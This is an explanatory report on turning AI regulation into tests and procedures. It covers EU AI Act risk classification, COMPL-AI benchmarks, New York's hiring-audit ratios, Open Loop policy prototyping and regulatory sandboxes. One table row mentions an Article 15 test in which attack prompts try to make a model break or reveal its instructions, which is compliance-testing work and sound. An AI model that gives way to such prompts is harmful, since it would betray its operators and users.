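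The 40% is only a rough estimate of the Act's ambiguity. appliedAI has an interest in wide adoption of AI, and the institutions in Brussels thought most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower-risk class. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* shows that thin descriptions of some systems caused part of the doubt, and that the 2023 analysis did not consider the exceptions in Article 6(3). Those exceptions could resolve some unclear cases and, as the CV tool shows, create new ones.

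The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* later classified 628 German AI start-ups under the final Act. Of these, 69 (11%) could not be classified, and 25.4% of the remaining 559 were high-risk. The drop from 40% to 11% is encouraging, but the two studies differ in more than the legal text. The later one covered only each start-up's riskiest use, and a language model did part of the sorting before people validated it. Language models usually return a category even where lawyers would disagree on one.

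### COMPL-AI and the missing tests

The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system is accurate, robust and secure enough, which requires measurement. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to provide such measurements for large language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They collected every duty in the Act that might apply to such a model, alone or as part of a high-risk system. They grouped the duties under six principles from the Act's preamble and restated them as 18 technical requirements, in terms that AI researchers already use. For each requirement they looked for existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) put the total number of benchmarks at 27 in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*.

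Four examples show the steps from article to test.

| Article | Duty | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The system must resist attempts to alter its behaviour | Cyberattack resilience | Attack prompts try to make the model break its instructions or reveal them |
| 50(1) | People must know that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure of AI presence | The model must deny being human in 74 scenarios, some of them misleading |
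| 13 | Deployers must be able to interpret the output | Interpretability | The model's stated confidence should match how often it is right |
| 50(2) | Output must carry a detectable mark | Traceability | A detector must find the watermark, even after paraphrasing |

Each step in turning a rule into a check can lose part of what the rule means. A provider can meet the disclosure duty with an on-screen notice, regardless of what the model answers when a user asks. A model that accurately estimates how often it is wrong is useful, but a recruiter may still be unable to tell why it ranked one CV above another.

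The team tested 12 models from 2024 and earlier. Overall scores, out of 1, ranged from 0.72 for the smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. The models did worst on fairness, scoring between 0.37 and 0.63. Today's models are far more capable, so the ranking is only of historical interest, and the gaps in the tests are more informative.

| Outcome | Requirements |
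|---|---|
| The test gave different scores to different models | Robustness, cyberattack resilience, capabilities, interpretability, disclosure, bias, fairness, harmful content |
| Every model scored 1 or close to it | Privacy, copyright |
| Every model scored 0 | Traceability |
| The team could not run its test | Suitability of training data |
| No usable test existed | Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome), explainability |
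| A form or summary instead of a test | General description, environmental impact, summary of risks, summary of evaluations |

The researchers had no access to the training data, so they had to guess which people's details a model might have memorised. Their test found no memorised details in any model, but the resulting perfect privacy scores do not mean that the models protected privacy. The zeros for traceability were accurate, since none of the models came with a watermark. The developers did not release what was needed to test the training data. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that no model they examined complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little.

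The overall score is hard to interpret in legal terms. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.71 for transparency, the average of 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for interpretability, 0.97 for disclosure and 0 for traceability. The team chose simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. However, a provider whose model lacks a watermark breaches Article 50(2) however well the model does elsewhere, and the overall score of 0.84 does not show the breach.

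According to the *COMPL-AI* project page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, the team is replacing benchmarks in the suite that have become too easy for the best models and adding coverage of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even on a benchmark of the same name, so a company that cites a COMPL-AI score has to say which version it used. The page's current list contains no test for copyright, privacy or traceability.

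### AI Verify

Singapore's government took a less legalistic approach with AI Verify, a testing framework that its media and technology regulator introduced in 2022 and released as open-source software in 2023. It combines automated tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with process checks, in which a company documents how it manages its system. It does not certify that a system is safe or set a pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues, who built an open-source tool for tests in regulatory sandboxes, judged AI Verify the existing tool closest in purpose to theirs, but found no documented way to combine its results with those of arbitrary outside tools.

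In 2025 the regulator and the foundation that maintains AI Verify ran a pilot to test finished applications, pairing 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that the context of an application determined which risks were worth testing, and that nobody had suitable test data, so people and AI models had to create it. Testers often had to check intermediate steps, such as which documents a chatbot had retrieved, as well as the final output. There was too much output for people to grade alone, so language models had to grade it and people had to check the grading. In July 2025 the two bodies turned the pilot into a standing programme.

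A fixed test suite like COMPL-AI gives the underlying model a standard score. If a hospital's summarising tool and a bank's chatbot need different tests, that score is of little use for judging either. Custom tests fit each tool better, but an authority can hardly compare them, and the company being assessed has a say in what they cover.

### New York's ratio

The rule that should have been easiest to automate was New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates. The auditor has to calculate one main number, the impact ratio, for each sex and ethnic group:

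impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. US authorities generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city requires only publication of the ratio and sets no minimum.

A spreadsheet can do this calculation, but deciding whether an employer has to do it is much harder. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two employers can therefore buy the same model and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring procedure.

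For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not tell whether an employer without a published audit had no tool to audit, had decided that its tool was out of scope, or was breaking the law. They called this situation "null compliance". Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of non-compliance, even though every published number is easy to check.

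Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that threshold, and some had clients who had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers had a reason to do so, since the city's fines for one violation a day could total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost far more.

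Even a correctly calculated ratio depends on choices that the law leaves open:

- **Which data.** The auditing firm Eticas.ai built a compliance tool for the law and found that it sets no requirements for the data. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, explain, a company can use records from any place and any period. Auditors also depend on whatever the client gives them.
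- **Which people.** Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes mainly Indigenous applicants. Many other applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also 30 of 100 people who gave no answer. If all of those were women, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find and concluded that missing data of this kind could often hide a violation.
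- **Which jobs.** The rules allow a vendor to pool data from several employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied four million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened between 2018 and 2022. Taken together, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the team examined each job separately, 10.62% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates had gone to those positions. The city's guidance does not address the difference.

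Cen and Alur (2024) describe the general problem in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The city's rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement did not close these gaps. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. That is a poor result for a rule that mainly requires dividing one number by another. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller blamed procedure, since the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted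 the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

Illinois has a rule that involves less calculation. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026, state law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for those decisions. Employers cannot satisfy the ban by publishing a number, but someone still has to prove the discrimination.

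### The case for computational compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that manual compliance will fail for AI. One product may contain dozens of models from different suppliers and learn from data sets too large for anyone to read. It may also change every week, so a lawyer's assessment could be out of date before it is finished. Companies that sell worldwide must comply with several AI laws at once, and by one estimate, complying with the AI Act alone could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost.

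One proposal is for software with two parts. An "Inspector" continuously checks the AI system against the law. When it finds a violation, it passes the details to a "Mechanic", which repairs the data, the model or the documents and calls the Inspector again. The Inspector has to report which provision the system violates and where, so a single overall score like COMPL-AI's would not be enough. It also has to avoid approving systems that break the law, because the Mechanic would not repair them.

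Marino and Lane offer a design and a way to benchmark it, but no working product, and they acknowledge that one of the conditions is an open research problem. The Inspector relies on untrusted suppliers for information such as what data a model was trained on, sometimes without access to that data. The New York auditors had the same difficulty with employers' records. If the information is false, the software will still certify it.

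The case for automated checks is strongest for facts that change faster than people can check them, such as whether a system is still keeping logs or whether its error rate has risen since last month. It is weaker for legal standards such as the AI Act's requirements for "appropriate" accuracy, traceability and explainability. Guldimann and colleagues point out that lawmakers use such words on purpose, to leave room for judges, and that an engineer cannot derive a threshold from them. An accuracy of 95% may be appropriate for sorting post but unacceptable for detecting tumours.

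Language models have weakened this objection but not removed it. A coder no longer has to reduce "appropriate" to a formula, because a model can read the provision and the facts and give a reasoned verdict. But measuring how often the verdicts are right requires correct answers, and for many cases no authority or court has provided them yet. If appliedAI could not classify 42 of 106 systems, an Inspector's definite answers for all 106 would include some guesses.

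Automatic repair also risks breaking a different law. Suppose the Inspector reports the impact ratio of 0.67 from the example above. The Mechanic's quickest fix is to lower the cut-off score for women until the ratio passes 0.8, but US civil rights law has prohibited different cut-off scores by sex or race in employment tests since 1991.

A more modest design would automate only the parts of a rule whose meaning is settled. The program for Article 6 would run until it reached an unsettled question, such as whether estimating someone's relevant experience counts as evaluating them, and then stop for a person to answer it. It would store the answer, the reason and the person's name. An inspector who disagreed could challenge the answer without first having to find it in the code.

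## Asking companies to try out a draft law

Turning a law into code exposes its gaps, but programmers usually begin only once the text is final. Policy prototyping looks for problems while the rule is still a draft. Its organisers give the draft to some of the organisations it would bind, ask them to apply it to their own products, and record where they find it unclear or unworkable.

Andrade and Kontschieder (2021), in *AI Impact Assessment*, trace policy prototyping to product design. A company planning a new ticket machine might build a cardboard version and watch strangers try to buy a ticket from it. If half of them press the wrong button, the designers move the button. In policy prototyping, companies try out a draft law in the same way, and if a company misreads an article, the drafters learn which wording to change.

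In a prototyping trial, a company has to pick a product, work through a draft article and report the result, which gives the drafter something specific to examine. A public consultation collects opinions. A company can reply that a duty is too vague without having tried to carry it out, and the drafter cannot easily tell a real obstacle from a dislike of the rule. However, anyone can reply to a consultation, including the patients and job applicants whom a law protects, while prototyping trials mostly involve the companies that would have to comply.

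In an EU forerunner to such trials, an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019, with a list of questions that companies could use to check their own systems. The group then invited organisations to try out the list until December. More than 350 stakeholders took part, and a revised version followed in July 2020. The pilot could improve the questions, but it was a poor guide to how companies would cope with mandatory ones, because the list was voluntary and a company could skip any question it found unworkable.

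### Ten companies and a mock law

Open Loop, a programme started and still supported by Facebook (now Meta), ran its first trial from September to November 2020. The Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, so the organisers wrote their own draft law, based on Facebook's response to a Commission policy paper from earlier that year. The Commission was considering outside checks on AI systems before they went on sale, but Facebook preferred that companies assess the risks themselves, much as the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data.

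The mock law gave a company four tasks: identify the risks to people's rights, judge how serious they are, choose measures against them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ten start-ups each chose a product to assess. Feedzai chose software that estimates whether an application for a bank account is fraudulent, and Rogervoice chose an app that lets deaf people make phone calls. Two companies, one of them the maker of a face-swapping app, took part only in the first week.

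The others read the law in week one, carried out a simplified assessment in week two and discussed it in week three. In week four they received a "playbook" with a step-by-step method and examples of harms and remedies. Only half of the participants had been confident they could comply using the legal text alone. After reading the playbook, all of them said they would change their assessment.

The companies identified risks and proposed measures, but most looked only for faults in the system itself, such as biased data, and overlooked wider effects, such as people relying too heavily on its output. They also tended to leave gaps when judging how serious a risk was and how much of it remained after their measures.

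Andrade and Kontschieder recommended that lawmakers regulate the procedure instead of listing high-risk uses, and let each company's assessment decide which further duties apply. Their results support this less well than they support the call for detailed guidance. An assessment can determine a company's duties only if the company judges how serious its risks are, and participants left gaps in that part. The trial also didn't test a law with a fixed list of uses, so it could not compare the two approaches. The recommendation closely resembled what Facebook had proposed before the trial began.

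Andrade and Kontschieder acknowledged several limits. Ten start-ups are too few to give representative figures and may not resemble larger firms. A full assessment can take three months to more than a year, so the figures for time and cost were estimates. Nobody enforced the mock law, and Andrade and Kontschieder suggested that regulators join future trials to test enforcement. Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, a later summary on the programme's website, leaves out these caveats and describes the results as "very promising".

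### Fifty-three companies and the real draft

For its next European trial, in June and July 2022, Open Loop was able to use the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. It worked with two Estonian ministries and Malta's digital innovation authority. Andrade and Zarra report in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that 62 people from 53 companies took part. Forty-two of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and only four had more than 250. Most participants had technical jobs, and about half had little or no experience of complying with digital regulation.

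Over three weeks, the participants read selected articles on a closed online forum and answered multiple-choice and open questions. Moderators asked follow-up questions. A majority judged the provisions they saw clear and feasible, but the detailed answers revealed four main problems.

Participants had little trouble saying which of the definitions, "provider" or "user" (which the final Act replaced with "deployer"), applied to them, but 45% of the 48 who answered disagreed that there is always a clear distinction between the two. Many companies build their products on other firms' models, so they are both users and providers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a user, but participants were less sure of its role if it supplied training data or built the tool into its own software.

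The organisers also described an online retailer that hires a consultancy to build a hiring model. The consultancy uses another firm's open-source software and a marketing company's training data, and the model turns out to be biased against women. Participants most often held the retailer liable, then the consultancy, and some also blamed the marketing company. The organisers labelled the retailer the user and the consultancy the provider. But the draft's definition of a provider also covered a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, which could well describe the retailer. Andrade and Zarra note that participants called the retailer both. They also did not check whether participants had chosen the right roles for themselves, so "clear on paper" means only that participants found the definitions clear.

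Providers had to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Most participants were somewhat confident that they could, but many found it hard to predict what customers would do, especially if they sold components for other firms' products. In one scenario, a company had intended its face-matching software for law enforcement, but investors and clients used it on dates and at parties. Most participants thought the company could have foreseen this, but the scenario had already described the misuse, and the difficult part is predicting it. As in 2020, participants talked more about causes of risk, such as biased data, than about what might happen to people.

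The draft required training data to be relevant, representative, "free of errors" and "complete". Participants considered the first two requirements feasible and the last two unrealistic. If a firm trains a hiring tool on 50,000 old applications and 1% of them contain a mistyped date, the data have 500 errors and the firm has broken the rule as written. Completeness was also a problem because data that are complete for one use may be incomplete for another.

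The organisers then showed participants a softer wording from the European Parliament, which required data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and as complete as possible. Some saw an improvement, while others objected that nobody could say when a company had done its best. The 500 mistyped dates would no longer be an automatic breach, but the company and an inspector could disagree about how many the company should have corrected.

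**Documentation.** Providers had to describe their systems in detail so that others could check them. Participants were mostly confident that they could do this but expected it to take too much work. They split evenly on whether they understood how much detail to give about the development process. One item required illustrations of the "external features" and "internal layout" of a product containing the AI system, which made little sense to firms that sell only software. Firms that built on another company's model often had no access to the training information the draft required.

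Some participants also doubted that regulators could use all this information without hiring many more people. Andrade and Zarra warned that the requirement could become a "paper tiger" if authorities lacked qualified staff to assess the documents. They also warned that small firms might reduce risk more by spending the money elsewhere.

### What the adopted Act changed

The 2024 Act dealt with some of these problems, at least in part.

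| Subject | 2021 draft | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Roles (Article 3) | Provider and user | Provider and deployer, with separate definitions for general-purpose models |
| Data (Article 10) | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | Relevant and sufficiently representative; "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose |
| Documentation (Article 11) | The full list of items for every provider | A similar list, but small companies may provide the items in a simplified way, using a form from the Commission |

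The data clause is the closest match between a finding and the final law, but its wording did not originate in the trial. Parliament was already considering that wording when the participants commented on it. At most, their answers gave negotiators another reason to keep it. The softer text also keeps the vagueness that some participants had complained about.

The change from "user" to "deployer" is a better candidate for a change influenced by the trial. Some participants had taken "user" to mean the patient on whom a hospital used the system, and Parliament adopted the new word in its position of June 2023. The only evidence of a connection is that the change came after the trial. The Act kept the basic division between the company that supplies a system and the one that uses it. Andrade and Zarra had suggested that the law define when a provider and a user who build a system together become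 "co-providers", but the Act contains no such category.

Other articles deal with some of the gaps between companies. Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, although many open-source components are exempt. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on them. This documentation helps with the missing training information, but member states had been discussing general-purpose systems since late 2021, before the trial.

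The simplified form resembles the templates that participants had asked for, but easing the burden on small firms was a common demand in the negotiations. The difficult items also remain on the list. Providers of AI components still have to supply pictures of a product's external features and internal layout, and explain the system's "main classification choices", the phrase participants had found least clear.

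The 2021 draft already required member states to give their authorities enough qualified staff, so the "paper tiger" warning was about whether member states would comply. Legislators justified the 2026 amendment partly by delays in setting up national authorities, which gives the warning some support. The amendment does not show how many documents the authorities will eventually read.

Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page about the whole programme, states that the 2024 Act incorporated many of the programme's key recommendations, including clearer definitions and more guidance. The Act does contain provisions on these subjects, but many other groups had also proposed them, and the page gives no evidence that Open Loop persuaded the legislators.

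### Answers instead of working systems

The 2022 trial was more like a well-organised consultation with follow-up questions, because participants did not have to comply with anything. They rated how confident they were that they could describe their systems and judged whether error-free data were feasible, but they did not write the documentation or clean a data set. The 2020 trial tested a mock law with far fewer companies, but it was closer to the definition of prototyping because its participants at least carried out a short assessment of a real product.

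This matters most where the answers were favourable, because a participant who feels confident about the documentation may not have discovered the problems yet. Participants can identify a phrase that makes no sense for software whether or not they have tried to comply. If the organisers had asked five companies to document the same invented system, they could have seen how far the companies' readings differed.

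The selection of articles also limited the findings. The trial covered definitions of the main roles, risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight, with an optional discussion of regulatory sandboxes. Companies were not asked to decide whether their systems were high-risk under Article 6, the question that appliedAI's staff often could not answer.

Andrade and Zarra acknowledged that companies the Act would regulate might give biased answers, that participants might over- or underestimate their ability to comply, and that start-ups might not represent larger firms. They called their recommendations tentative. Both the participants and Meta, which the Act would also regulate, had an interest in lighter duties. Meta offered the companies talks with its research teams and gave advertising credits for its platforms to some of those that continued to the next phase.

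The participants' interests differed. At least five sold tools or services for AI governance, and their market grows as duties become stricter. One of them, Credo AI, argued that providers should always document their data requirements and wanted the draft to specify more precisely which risks companies had to assess. Several of the final recommendations, such as more qualified staff for regulators, would not have reduced anyone's duties. The complaint about error-free data is persuasive whoever makes it, because anyone can check it against a real data set. The claim that documentation costs too much depends more on trusting the companies, since none measured the cost.

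### Open Loop outside the EU

The programme's other trials mostly concerned guidance or techniques that companies could adopt voluntarily, according to Open Loop.

| Country | Start | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | February 2021 | A framework and practical playbook for explaining AI systems |
| Brazil and Uruguay | September 2022 | Techniques for removing identifying details from data |
| India | January 2023 | A method for involving affected groups in AI development |
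| United States | Late 2023 | A risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency |
| United Kingdom | September 2024 | Principles on AI from the competition authority, and the market for large AI models |
| India | July 2025 | Anonymising data under the country's new data protection law |

Like the European trial, the US trial tested a text written by a public body. Because NIST's framework is voluntary, the agency can revise it without going back to a legislature, so findings that arrive after publication are still useful. But a company can ignore a voluntary recommendation it finds too hard, so it has less reason to report the problem. The UK trial covered barriers to competition in a market where Meta itself offers models, so readers have more reason to want independent evidence.

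### Prototyping human oversight

Researchers not sponsored by a technology company have tested one of the Act's hardest duties. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The wording of this basic requirement hardly changed between the draft that Open Loop's participants read and the final law.

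In 2022, most participants thought that a doctor or judge should be able to operate an AI system with little technical skill, but that overseeing one required at least average skill and often more. A doctor may need an explanation of one result, while a risk manager needs to know the system's error rate and where its data are biased. The draft did not clearly separate operating a system from overseeing it. The final Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 lists what the system must enable these people to do, such as interpreting its output correctly, overriding it and stopping it, but does not specify how much skill this takes.

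Ooms, Cools and colleagues examined the same duty in their 2025 study *From Policy to Practice*. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, the study brought together companies, civil society groups and technical experts, whereas Open Loop's 2022 trial had recruited mainly AI companies. Participants worked through four phases, from mapping a system's technical properties and how organisations would use it to drafting the compliance documents. The drafts served as prototypes, so participants could see whether the legal requirement gave them enough to write down.

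The participants found the vague legal terms a problem, but they also saw an advantage in their flexibility, which let people with different perspectives shape the documents. Open Loop's participants had mostly asked for more precise guidance. The difference may reflect who took part. A start-up with a deadline wants to know when it has done enough, while a civil society group may not want a company to decide alone what oversight means. The two trials also used different methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of the participants from that of the task.

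A well-written oversight plan may still fail in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take many resources because people oversee AI in different settings.

For a tool that ranks CVs, a checklist might ask whether the recruiter can override the ranking. This takes a minute to answer, and the answer is yes even if no recruiter ever does it. An empirical test might give 30 recruiters 40 ranked applications each, with four deliberate mistakes in every set. At five minutes per application, the test would take 100 hours of staff time. If the recruiters caught 48 of the 120 mistakes, the provider still would not know whether a 40% success rate counts as effective oversight, because Article 14 sets no threshold. It would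 also have to repeat the test for a hospital or a court.

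## Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

In a regulatory sandbox, a company spends a limited time developing and testing a product it means to sell, under a plan agreed with a regulator. The regulator's staff comment as the work proceeds, so a provider that cannot tell whether its human-oversight test went well enough has a formal way to ask the authority that will later inspect it. Open Loop's participants instead discussed a draft law with moderators from a technology company's project.

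### The British financial sandbox

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to a 2016 UK scheme for financial technology. A start-up with a new payment app needed a licence before it could serve customers, but the best way to show that the app was safe was to let some customers use it. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), therefore let such firms try their products on a small number of customers for a few months, with a restricted licence and agreed safeguards. It could also waive some of its own rules for the test. In the first two rounds, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test.

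The figures usually cited for the FCA's sandbox are favourable. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that firms that completed successful tests received 6.6 times more investment than their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Selection probably explains much of the investment figure. The FCA chose firms with promising products, and the figure covers only those whose tests succeeded, so investors would have favoured many of them anyway.

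It is fairer to compare participants with similar firms that stayed outside the sandbox. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes a major study that did this and still found that participants raised significantly more capital. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements put the increase at about 15%, which is useful to a start-up but much less than 6.6 times.

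The faster authorisation is easier to attribute to the sandbox, because FCA staff already know a product when the full application arrives. But the time saved is smaller if one counts the months a firm spent preparing and running its test. Both figures measure what the firms gained, not whether the FCA wrote better rules afterwards. Critics also object that a sandbox can make a firm look officially approved while leaving wider risks unaddressed.

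The UK and Norway later opened sandboxes for AI products. The Commission included the idea in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

### What Articles 57 and 58 require

Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the amended version allows countries to share a sandbox or join an existing one that covers them equally well. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may also run one at EU level for the systems it supervises. Companies take part voluntarily.

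Take the software firm whose CV tool estimates each applicant's years of relevant experience. It does not know whether this counts as profiling, which would make the tool high-risk. It applies to its national sandbox, and under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* the authority has three months to decide. A small firm pays nothing except for exceptional costs. The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which might read like this in simplified form:

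```
System:         ranks applicants for warehouse jobs; not yet on sale
Aim:            find out whether the experience estimate is profiling
Duties covered: Article 10 (data), Article 14 (human oversight)
Personal data:  yes; the data protection authority takes part
Safeguards:     a recruiter reads every rejected application
End date:       six months after the start
```

The plan's headings come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules. If the firm wants to try the tool on real applicants, it must also include a plan for that test. While the project runs, the authority gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the firm's measures against them work. If it finds a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce, it can suspend or end the project.

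Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on what the two sides did and learned. Under the draft, the report must describe the main legal questions and how they were resolved, any serious incidents, and any tests or methods that others could reuse. The authority has two months to deliver it. On request, the authority gives the firm written proof of the activities it completed.

The exit report has limited legal force. Inspectors and notified bodies (the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments) must take it "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent. However, the draft rules out any presumption of conformity, and leaving the sandbox does not give a company permission to sell. A company that follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, gets that presumption for the matching duties without any supervision, while a company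 supervised in a sandbox for half a year does not. The difference is defensible, since a sandbox plan may cover only two of the Act's duties, but it gives companies less reason to apply.

The better-known incentive is protection from fines. If a participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. This is narrower than an FCA waiver, because the rule still applies and only the fine is removed. It may also be of little use to a firm with an unfinished product, since most of the Act's duties start when a company sells a system or puts it into use. Protection under other laws could be more valuable. If the data protection authority actively supervised the project and gave guidance on compliance, it cannot impose GDPR fines for that work.

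Participants remain liable for harm they cause to other people. If the CV tool wrongly rejects an applicant during a live test, she can still seek damages. The Regulatory Review notes the criticism that this liability could deter developers, but without it the applicant would bear any loss from the firm's experiment.

The Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes are late. The Commission took comments on its draft until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*), and the EU's data protection supervisor sent formal comments in March (EDPS, 2026). Buscemi and colleagues still called it a draft in October. By then, the 2026 amendment had moved the deadline mentioned in the draft and required the final rules to cover governance as well. National authorities have therefore had to design their sandboxes around a text that may still change.

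### Spain's eleven systems

Spain created its sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the AI Act was final, and work began in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) announced the end of the first round on 12 June 2026. The programme received 44 applications, and 11 systems finished.

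The participants first received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had their compliance checked. The sandbox also produced 16 guides, which Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published in December 2025. The OECD's *Spanish AI regulatory sandbox pilot guidelines for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) lists two introductory guides, technical guides on 13 subjects from risk management to incident reporting, and a checklist manual for self-assessment.

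These free guides cover technical documentation, for which companies still had no harmonised standard to follow in October 2026. They are non-binding, and a company that follows them gets no presumption of compliance in Spain or anywhere else.

It is hard to establish how much the companies contributed to the guides. The ministry describes them as "developed and improved" during the sandbox, and the OECD lists participants among the contributors, alongside technical advisers, national authorities and an expert group. Neither identifies a passage that changed because a company could not follow it. If AESIA released the versions participants first received, anyone could compare them with the published ones and see which instructions had failed in use. The agency published the guides six months before the closing event, so lessons from those months could only have been included in later updates.

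The ministry gave diplomas to the 11 systems that finished but did not report how many had met each requirement, which requirements caused the most trouble, or why one of the original 12 did not finish. Those results would have been the most useful to other companies. The sandbox showed that firms with public support can work through the Act's duties, but not what this would cost an unsupported firm or whether such a firm could do it from the guides alone.

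### Germany's two medical devices

Germany simulated a regulatory sandbox before it had a legal basis for a real one. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecoms, is due to become the country's main authority for the AI Act. In May 2025 it began the seven-month simulation with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. Two companies developing medical devices took part for about five months.

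According to the Bundesnetzagentur's final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, no technical testing took place. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The central issue instead became the overlap between the AI Act, EU medical-device law and the GDPR.

One of these laws can make it harder to comply with another. A hypothetical start-up wants to sell software that detects skin cancer in photographs. The AI Act requires its data to be representative, so it needs images of many skin types and rare tumours. Hospitals have such images, but they took them to treat patients, and the GDPR puts strict conditions on reusing health data for another purpose. Medical-device law requires clinical evidence that the software works, and trying an unapproved device on patients is a regulated study. Each requirement is reasonable, but the company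 needs data to prove that its product is safe and legal permission to get that data.

The AI Act lets a public-interest project in a real sandbox process existing personal data if it needs them, keeps them secure, does not pass them on and deletes them afterwards. The simulation probably could not use this partial solution, because it ended in 2025 and the provision did not apply until August 2026. The amendment in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) addresses another part of the problem by letting the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements for certain products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. That could spare a device maker from proving the same thing twice, but it would not help the maker obtain photographs.

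The simulation's most practical results concern whom to admit. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that an authority:

- choose cases in which the legal uncertainty is a real obstacle, matters to other companies too and is more than a lawyer could clear up;
- ask for thorough documentation and software that someone can already test;
- confirm before admission that suitable test data exist;
- reject products that are so far advanced that the company can no longer change them.

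The pilot's own two companies would have struggled to meet these criteria. The criteria also conflict, because a young product has no data, and by the time it has some, it is expensive to change. The regulator suggests offering different support at different stages, such as an early legal study and a technical check shortly before launch, so some companies would return.

The companies also often expected more than an authority can give, because officials may explain what the rules require but do not act as a company's lawyers. Each participant received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* adds that the two cases led to a separate document for other manufacturers to use, which sets out the high-risk requirements for AI-based medical devices.

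### Testing an assistant that writes legal assessments

EUSAIR, a two-year EU-funded project, prepares national authorities for their sandboxes. It planned pilots for up to 90 products from October 2025 to June 2026. In the pilot that Buscemi and colleagues describe, project staff acted as the authority and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology did the testing.

The product was itself a compliance tool, an assistant that an Italian start-up had built on a language model. It interviews a company in English, French or Italian and then writes the company's data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before some uses of personal data. If the assistant leaves out a risk, a customer without legal training may never notice.

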